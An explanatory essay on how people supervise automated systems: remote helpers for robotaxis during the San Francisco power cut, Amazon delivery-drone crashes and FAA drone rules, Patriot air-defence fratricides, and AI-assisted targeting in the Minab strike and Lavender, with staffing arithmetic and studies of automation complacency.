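Waymo's figures work out to one helper on duty for every 43 cars in the fleet. Aurora's letter gives no ratio, though the company once stated an initial goal of one person for every ten trucks. As with warehouse robots, whether such ratios are enough depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes to answer.

If N cars each make r requests an hour, and each request takes a helper h hours, the average number of busy helpers is

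N × r × h.

Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, and each asks for help once every two hours and needs one minute of a helper's time. The resulting 1,500 requests an hour would keep 25 helpers busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy helpers will usually stay within about 10 of that average, so 70 helpers are more than enough.

If every car needs help three times as often, handling the requests takes 75 helpers. With only 70 on duty, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

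| Each car asks | Time per answer | Helpers needed | After one hour with 70 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | 1 minute | 25 | No lasting queue |
| Every hour | 1 minute | 50 | No lasting queue |
| Every 40 minutes | 1 minute | 75 | 300 cars waiting, about 4 minutes for an answer |
| Every 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 150 | 2,400 cars waiting, more than an hour for an answer |

The request rates and answer times are assumptions, because the companies withheld the real figures. But the table shows how suddenly a service can fail. It works normally with enough requests to keep 50 helpers busy, and with enough for 75 it falls further behind every minute. In practice, a surge may also slow each answer, because the helper has to understand a more confusing scene.

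Requests for remote help can surge when one event, such as a snowstorm or a power cut, affects every car in a city at once. The number of staff needed on an ordinary day doesn't predict how many are needed during such an event.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and slow answers in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

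The city's account describes much more disruption. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports a similar count from Waymo, with 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders.

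SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) instead reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars probably stopped more than once, so the number of cars may be well below 1,500, though still more than a few.

The total number of questions can't explain the backlog on its own. Even if the cars had asked for help at all 7,000 signals they crossed, 70 helpers could have answered every request in 100 minutes, at a minute each. Either the requests were bunched into a much shorter time, or they took far longer than a minute each, or fewer helpers were available. Waymo described a concentrated spike, which suggests bunching. But Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so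 one might have to move before another could. A helper who deals with each car separately may therefore give the right answer to a car that still can't move.

The power cut also tested the companies' claim that their vehicles are safe without an answer from a remote helper. The claim held in a narrow sense, because a car standing still at a junction is unlikely to hit anyone. But the cars idled in traffic lanes, endangering people who needed an ambulance or a fire engine. Other drivers can get around one stopped taxi, but hundreds can block traffic across a district, so a fallback that is acceptable for a single vehicle has to be judged again for the whole fleet.

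The emergency services also struggled to get through by phone. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo took 53 minutes to answer one call.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request confirmation from remote helpers less often. It has updated the cars with information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". Waymo introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they have become a greater burden as the fleet has grown. Reducing them eases the queue for less money than hiring more helpers, but it also removes a human check in the conditions where Waymo once thought one was needed. The update also won't prevent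 surges in requests that have other causes.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company can add helpers as demand rises and that the helpers' location had made no difference in the power cut. His colleague Sam Cooper said staffing for major incidents had improved but gave no number, and Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of helpers to cars. Zoox also limits demand for helpers by monitoring how busy they are and, if necessary, reducing the number of taxis available. A company can do this quickly only if the taxis it withdraws can find somewhere to park without a helper.

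### New rules for remote staff

California has gone furthest in regulating this work. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April that set standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. Both need training and a valid driving licence. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the final rules require a special permit only for remote drivers, whereas the draft required one for both roles. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) shows that the department also changed its definitions of the two roles after companies complained that the definitions didn't match industry standards.

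Waymo can use helpers in the Philippines under the rules, because the department told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts as valid. The limits on truckers' driving hours also apply to people who drive heavy trucks remotely, but not to remote assistants. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and May Mobility gives its helpers a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

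Several of the rules respond to problems like those in San Francisco. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can also order driverless vehicles out of an emergency area, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Such an order could cause a surge of requests for remote help if many cars must reroute through blocked streets.

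Companies must now report each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. This would cover the roughly 63 retrievals in San Francisco, but probably not most of the 1,593 long stops, because a stop doesn't count if the car moves off after a helper's advice. The committee's summary of the rules mentions no minimum number of helpers and no duty to report how often vehicles request help, so the public would still lack the main figure that Markey asked for.

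Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' operations, though he accepted that remote helpers "are not inherently unsafe" and may make the vehicles safer.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants California to go further and make companies prove that their vehicles can handle major events before they deploy them. He has little power to require this himself. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled around the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some shuttle buses got trapped in the traffic. In his letter to the state, Lurie blames the cars' trouble with crowds and heavy traffic rather than a shortage of helpers, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

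## Delivery drones and the number of aircraft per person

A delivery drone can't wait for advice as long as a driverless taxi parked at the kerb, because hovering drains its battery and it soon has to fly home or land. Delivery companies also want each employee to look after many drones, most of them too far away to see. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight.

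### From the depot to the garden

Amazon's MK30 drone carries up to 5 pounds (2.3 kg) as far as 7.5 miles. It takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies forward on its wings at about 70 mph, no higher than 400 feet (122 metres). The company plans much of the flight in advance. The FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) states that the drone returns along a predefined route at an assigned altitude.

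In the air, the software has to track the drone's position and height above the ground, and detect other aircraft and any obstacles that have appeared since Amazon planned the route. At the customer's home, the drone needs a clear spot below and a clear path back up. It drops the package from about 13 feet, then climbs straight up. In Waco, Texas, a drone clipped an internet cable during this climb on 18 November 2025. Its propellers had some damage, but nobody was hurt.

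The Waco drone then used its fallback, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or multiple system failures can trigger it. The drone switches to vertical flight, scans its surroundings for a clear spot and lands there, and a recovery team collects it.

This is harder than pulling over, because the drone has to find the spot while avoiding whatever caused the problem. Amazon tested this in Oregon in February 2025 by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying a second drone above its MK30 drone. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone and descended away from it, but hit the cart on the way down. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed.

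### Two drones that shut down in the air

Two MK30s had crashed at the same test site on 16 December 2024. The first had dropped its package and flown back to its landing pad, but it was still 217 feet (66 metres) up when it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet.

The drones used lidar to measure their height. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, false lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed. Cutting the power is the right action on the ground, so the error was in the measurement, not the decision. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

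The update is a factor in both Bloomberg's and FLYING's accounts, but they disagree about the weather. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that the drones were flying in light rain. FLYING says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the two prongs and the lidar) detected the ground, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. At 217 feet, neither prong would have been pressed, so the software would have rejected the lidar's reading. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. The company called it "irresponsible" to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes, and said that it had found other ways to do what the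 prongs did. It now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

A person watching could not have saved the first drone, since an object falls 217 feet in about four seconds. In that time, they would have had to notice the loss of power, understand it and restart the propellers while the drone was still high enough to stop its fall. An observer had four minutes to keep the second drone from starting its landing, if it had enough battery to stay in the air and the observer suspected that both drones had the same fault.

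### Seven minutes in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 delivery drones making commercial flights from Amazon's site in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane. A construction crew had raised it between 7:30 and 8:00 am, about 1.25 miles from the drones' base. Amazon's ground crews checked for new obstacles from a rooftop twice a day. They had finished the morning check at about 6:58 am, before the crane went up, and the next was due around midday.

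The first drone took off at 9:47:24. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the investigators' factual account, says its data stopped at 9:49:03, when the drone was about 200 feet up and 150 feet west of the crane. The crane's operator felt an impact and stopped work to inspect the damage. The second drone took off at 9:56:25 and hit the crane less than two minutes later.

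The planned altitude was part of the problem. Amazon's route was at about 200 feet, and the operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet, so the drones would have had almost no clearance even if they had flown exactly as planned. The operator estimated that the impacts were lower, at 150 to 165 feet, which doesn't match the first drone's recorded altitude.

The second drone's data show that it dropped from 200 feet to 60 feet in four seconds, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). According to FLYING, it is unclear whether the drone dropped before or after the impact. It probably dropped afterward, because it fell nearly as fast as in free fall and lost contact on the far side of the crane. Neither account reports what the drones' obstacle sensors detected.

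Someone watching a live camera would have had little time to save the first drone. At 67 mph it covered about 98 feet a second, so a boom that became visible 500 feet ahead would have left about five seconds to react. But the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. Holding all departures on a route where an aircraft had just disappeared would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody knew about the crane, and software could do that automatically.

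Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona and announced that they would resume on 3 October, after an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The review found no system faults, and Amazon introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The extra inspections shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but a crew can still put one up just after an inspection.

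### How many drones one person can watch

The FAA has no standard ratio of delivery drones to supervisors. Companies have flown drones beyond the operator's sight under individual waivers and exemptions, and the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would continue to judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) reports that the proposed rule sets no number but would forbid a company to assign anyone more aircraft than that person can manage safely, in normal conditions and in emergencies. Zipline, Wing and Amazon can therefore have different ratios, and a company can raise its own only by convincing the FAA that the higher number is safe.

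The number of drones each supervisor watches has a large effect on the cost of a delivery. The estimates here assume that a supervisor costs $30 an hour and that each delivery takes 15 minutes of flight, since a round trip at the MK30's full range takes about 13 minutes. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. The table shows the minimum number of full-time supervisors needed to meet that goal, if each works 2,000 hours a year and always has a full set of drones to watch.

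| Drones per person | Supervision cost per delivery | Supervisors for 500 million deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.50 | 62,500 |
| 5 | $1.50 | 12,500 |
| 20 | $0.38 | about 3,100 |
| 100 | $0.08 | about 600 |

One person per drone would make most small deliveries uneconomic. Going from 1 drone per person to 20 saves more than $7 per delivery, while going from 20 to 100 saves only another 30 cents. At Amazon's target volume, those 30 cents would add up to $150 million a year, so the company would still have a reason to seek the higher ratio.

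Amazon's crashes suggest that regulators should judge the number of drones per supervisor, like the number of remote helpers for taxis, by what happens when several vehicles have the same problem at once. In both pairs of crashes, the second drone failed within ten minutes of the first, apparently for the same reason. Some failures also happen too fast for any ratio to help. Even a supervisor watching only the first drone in Oregon probably could not have saved it.

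### From the pilot to the company

Part 108 would replace many of the individual exemptions with two kinds of approval. The FAA could quickly issue permits for lower-risk operations. According to Supply Chain Dive, a package delivery permit would allow a company up to 100 active drones, each weighing up to 55 pounds, in areas up to the third of five levels of population density, which includes suburbs. The limit of 100 applies to the whole company, so it doesn't determine how many drones each person watches. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would require a more thorough FAA review of the company and a formal safety management system.

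A remote pilot is now responsible for the safety of each flight. Companies with a certificate would instead need an operations supervisor, with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Because the drones fly themselves, the coordinators would be on the loop. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe.

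The shift fits what happened in Tolleson, where the timing of the rooftop checks mattered more than anything a pilot did during flight. Accident reports still reflect the older approach. In the Oregon test with the cart, the NTSB blamed the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, but it also listed "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings. The weakness of the new approach is that a coordinator may be responsible for intervening but lack the time or information to do it.

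The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, so it is too early to say what has changed. The White House office that reviews regulations had had it since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. In July, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that what was already public was "very much what's coming" (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

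The European Union regulates drones according to the risk of each operation. Under its 2019 drone regulation, most deliveries beyond the pilot's sight fall into a "specific" category. The company assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the national authority sets conditions based on that risk. Britain kept this framework after Brexit, and its Civil Aviation Authority adopted its own version of the standard risk assessment method in 2025. The EU also lets countries designate U-space zones, where crewed aircraft not under air traffic control must make their position electronically visible.

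### Who has to get out of the way

The FAA's proposal doesn't require that visibility, and this has caused the biggest dispute. Drones would have to detect and yield to aircraft broadcasting their position with ADS-B Out, a radio that many aircraft carry. If a crewed aircraft had neither ADS-B Out nor an approved alternative, its pilot would usually have to yield to the drone. There are exceptions for aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports, for the busy airspace around large airports, and for the most densely populated areas.

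Outside the exceptions, the proposal would allow a drone and a crewed aircraft to share airspace when neither can detect the other electronically. The drone wouldn't need sensors to find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and the pilot would have to spot a small drone by eye. If a crop-spraying plane flying at 140 mph approached a drone flying at 67 mph head-on, a pilot who saw the drone 1,000 feet away would have just over three seconds to avoid a collision. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude.

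Pilots who do broadcast also object that the proposal would ban drones from using ADS-B Out. DLA Piper (2025) reports that critics call the result a "one-way visibility gap". Drones could detect these pilots' planes without being visible to the planes' equipment, so the pilots would have to trust the drones' software to yield. The FAA has long restricted ADS-B Out broadcasts from drones because too many could overload the frequency. In its response to the proposal, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the Tolleson collisions as a sign of a "systemic problem" that must be resolved first.

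More than half of about 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Some commenters argued that the only workable solution is for every low-flying aircraft to broadcast its position, perhaps with a cheap portable device. Others thought drone companies should bear more of the cost and fit sensors that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, though critics of that idea call the sensors unproven and prohibitively expensive. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but was concerned about the burden on pilots.

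In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on these issues for two weeks (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2026). Among other things, it asked whether portable devices can warn the pilot when they stop working. This matters because a pilot unaware that the device had failed would expect the drone to yield, but the drone would not detect the plane. These provisions are probably the most likely to change in the final rule.

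At an industry meeting, the overwhelming majority of drone operators said they would have to stop their current operations under the rule as proposed, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*.

### Noise over College Station

Residents object to successful flights as well as crashes. In College Station, Texas, people compared Amazon's drones to chainsaws, leaf blowers and a "giant hive of bees", and some called them an invasion of personal space. Mayor John Nichols urged the FAA to reject an expansion that would have more than doubled the size and frequency of the service. Amazon stopped flying there in August 2025, though FLYING doesn't attribute this to the complaints.

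The FAA's main response is to study noise before it approves a site. According to its review for Kansas City, Amazon may change its operations, if warranted, to reduce negative effects. Under Part 108, companies would have to tell the FAA where they want to fly and roughly how many flights they plan a day. If the FAA publishes those figures, residents could use them to judge how much noise to expect, but the agency would still make the decision.

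## Weapons in which a person approves or can stop the attack

Air-defence crews, like drone supervisors, may have only seconds or minutes to act, but their mistakes are far more serious. They can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft by firing wrongly, or let a missile through by firing too late. Staff who choose targets for air strikes usually have longer. In both jobs, armed forces rely on a person who must approve the attack or can stop it, although software now does much of the preparation for that decision.

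### How Patriot classifies a radar track

The US Army's Patriot system consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software tracks each object that the radar detects and classifies it by its flight profile, which includes its speed, height and path. The system also sends the object a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Missiles can't answer the query, so it can't distinguish them from a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed.

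Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience, describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator is then on the loop and can veto an engagement, but has few other ways to influence what the software does. The operator can abort a missile in flight, but only in the short time before it hits.

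Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft share the sky with missiles and classification errors are more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

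This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to manage each step themselves. Hawley says the Army came out of the war complacent about the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as it began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew fired after their screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them.

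The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide rather than the threat Iraq posed. The criteria were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

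The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

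According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves rather than just failing to veto a launch. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

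Friendly flights also outnumbered enemy missiles in this war by about 4,000 to one, according to a 2005 estimate by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. As with face recognition in shops, even a small error rate matters when the system is looking for something so rare. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would be false.

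### An order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot engaged them. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it could fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

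An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. His objection is persuasive as it applies to the order, because the commanders' safeguard meant that an instruction to prepare had the effect of an instruction to fire. By his count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

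Patriot remains in service with the United States and more than a dozen other countries. Phalanx guns on American and allied warships can also fire automatically at incoming missiles while the crew watches. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in under seven seconds, so the gun might fire too late if the crew had to approve first.

Requiring approval doesn't prevent mistakes either. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot incidents alongside three cases, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, in which people decided to fire and shot down an airliner.

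### How Maven builds a list of targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to train software to recognise objects in drone video. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, draws on more than 150 data inputs. Its image-recognition software marks possible vehicles, equipment and buildings in satellite and drone images. Maven combines these marks with other intelligence about the same places, including records of military sites, so that staff can examine all of it and propose a target.

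*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials relied on Maven in 2026 to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for attacking them. People still reviewed the targets, and commanders approved the strikes. Users can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

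Several inputs can depend on the same source, so more data doesn't always mean more evidence. If a map label, a target file and a written summary all come from one old database entry, their agreement is no better evidence than the entry itself. A reviewer who sees all three may still be more confident that the target is valid than the entry justifies.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children.

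The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not released its report. Officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and The New York Times.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several more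 times without correcting the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

Targeting staff were also using satellite imagery that was seven years old. NDTV reports that it did not show the school, but an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Either the image was older than reported, or staff did not recognise the school in it. A newer image would have solved the first problem, but staff might still have failed to recognise the school.

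The site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to NDTV, Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for data quality or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir was not responsible for providing.

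Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Officials in the preliminary inquiry also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report in the Oman Observer. These accounts are compatible with the later finding of over-reliance. People had left the wrong label in the database for years, and trust in the software may have made anyone using it less likely to question that label before the strike.

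The military had other chances to catch the mistake. Commanders can order target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. Vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, so officials either left out the school or failed to identify it.

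No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. This step was optional too, and Central Command had cut its team of such specialists from ten people to one. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each check took an hour, ten specialists could review 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, but one would need about half a year.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

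### Twenty seconds for a name

Israel has used AI systems in Gaza to propose people and buildings as targets and to track people to their homes, as Common Dreams notes. The most detailed account of Lavender, the system that proposed people, is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects.

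According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that the target was a man could catch only some of these errors, because a man the software had wrongly labelled a militant would pass. Checking every name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours in total. Investigating each one independently for two hours would take 74,000 hours, or a year's work for 37 people.

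The Israeli army denies this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and the army has not published its review records, so outsiders can't establish how long a typical check took. The rules may also have required a careful examination that some officers didn't carry out.

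The Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, is less disputed. The Israeli army has said that it uses the system to produce targets quickly and that a human analyst examines each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system had produced 100 in a single day (about one every 14 minutes).

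### What experiments show about approvers and monitors

In 2004 an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had been studying this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in their watch. His subjects watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported each double jump. The pointer made 12 of these every half hour, whereas a Patriot crew may wait far longer for a real missile. The subjects missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

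People also monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in a simulated cockpit in 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation dealt with engine faults, some of which it missed. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all of them when monitoring the engine was their only task, so the problem was partly workload.

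People who approve attacks can trust a machine too much even when they have already formed their own opinion. In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, civilian participants judged whether the people in a simulated drone attack were enemies or civilians. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer. When it differed from theirs, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images were deliberately hard to judge, so the effect is probably smaller when the evidence is clear.

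Training may help people avoid relying too much on AI. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults from nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so it is unclear how well the result applies to trained officers.

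The way a system presents its output also affects people's decisions. In a simulated air-defence task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) found that a wrong recommendation about what to do harmed decisions more than wrong information about what the aircraft was. A screen that shows "descending, no IFF reply" leaves more of the judgment to the crew than one that shows "anti-radiation missile".

### When approval involves judgment

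US policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a person can approve an attack without exercising much judgment. Approvers need enough time to understand the case, and information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. They also need real authority to refuse without expecting punishment, and a workload that lets them give each case enough attention. The table applies these conditions to the four cases.

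| Case | Time | Independent information | Authority to refuse | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About a minute | Very little, because the crew had no direct link to headquarters | Yes, but training encouraged early firing | One urgent track |
| F/A-18 | Almost none once a launcher was ready | Enough to abort, according to the Army board | Yes, but the officer did not expect the launch | One urgent track |
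| Minab | Much longer, though orders shortened it | Available, but not linked to the target database | Yes, commanders decide | More than 1,000 targets in a day |
| Lavender, according to the officers | About 20 seconds | Little or none used | Formally yes | Up to 37,000 names |

None of the four cases clearly met all the conditions, but the remedies differ. More time would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but they couldn't have waited if the missile had been real. They needed narrower criteria, the missing codes and a link to headquarters, all of which the Army could have provided beforehand. The officer in the F/A-18 case needed a control whose effect was obvious.

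The Minab strike is harder to excuse because the school posed no immediate threat and the evidence that it was a school had existed for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguishes planned targets from those that forces identify during combat, when they may have to respond without time to plan. She told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing". A commander could have postponed the strike until someone had compared the old label with a recent picture.

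Formal authority is also the easiest condition to meet on paper. An officer who may reject any name on a list, but has only 20 seconds to decide and no other source of information, will rarely find a reason to reject one.

### Fewer errors per strike, but more strikes

Supporters of these systems argue that people make many of the same mistakes without them. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after staff got the intended target's location wrong and their databases did not show the embassy's current address. People can also misread correct data. When the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, its computer had shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

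Software could have caught the error at Minab by comparing the target database with public maps and recent satellite images. Some targeting experts hope that such checks will flag anomalies for a person to review, and the Pentagon introduced an AI programme of this kind in June 2026. Palantir has also reportedly changed its software since the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Software doesn't tire after checking 900 targets, and it can recheck every target on the morning of an attack.

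A separate check is most useful when it draws on different information from the human reviewers. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, reviewers catch five, and an automatic comparison with recent images independently catches four of the other five, one wrong target remains. If the automatic check instead uses the same outdated database as the reviewers, it may catch none of the five they missed.

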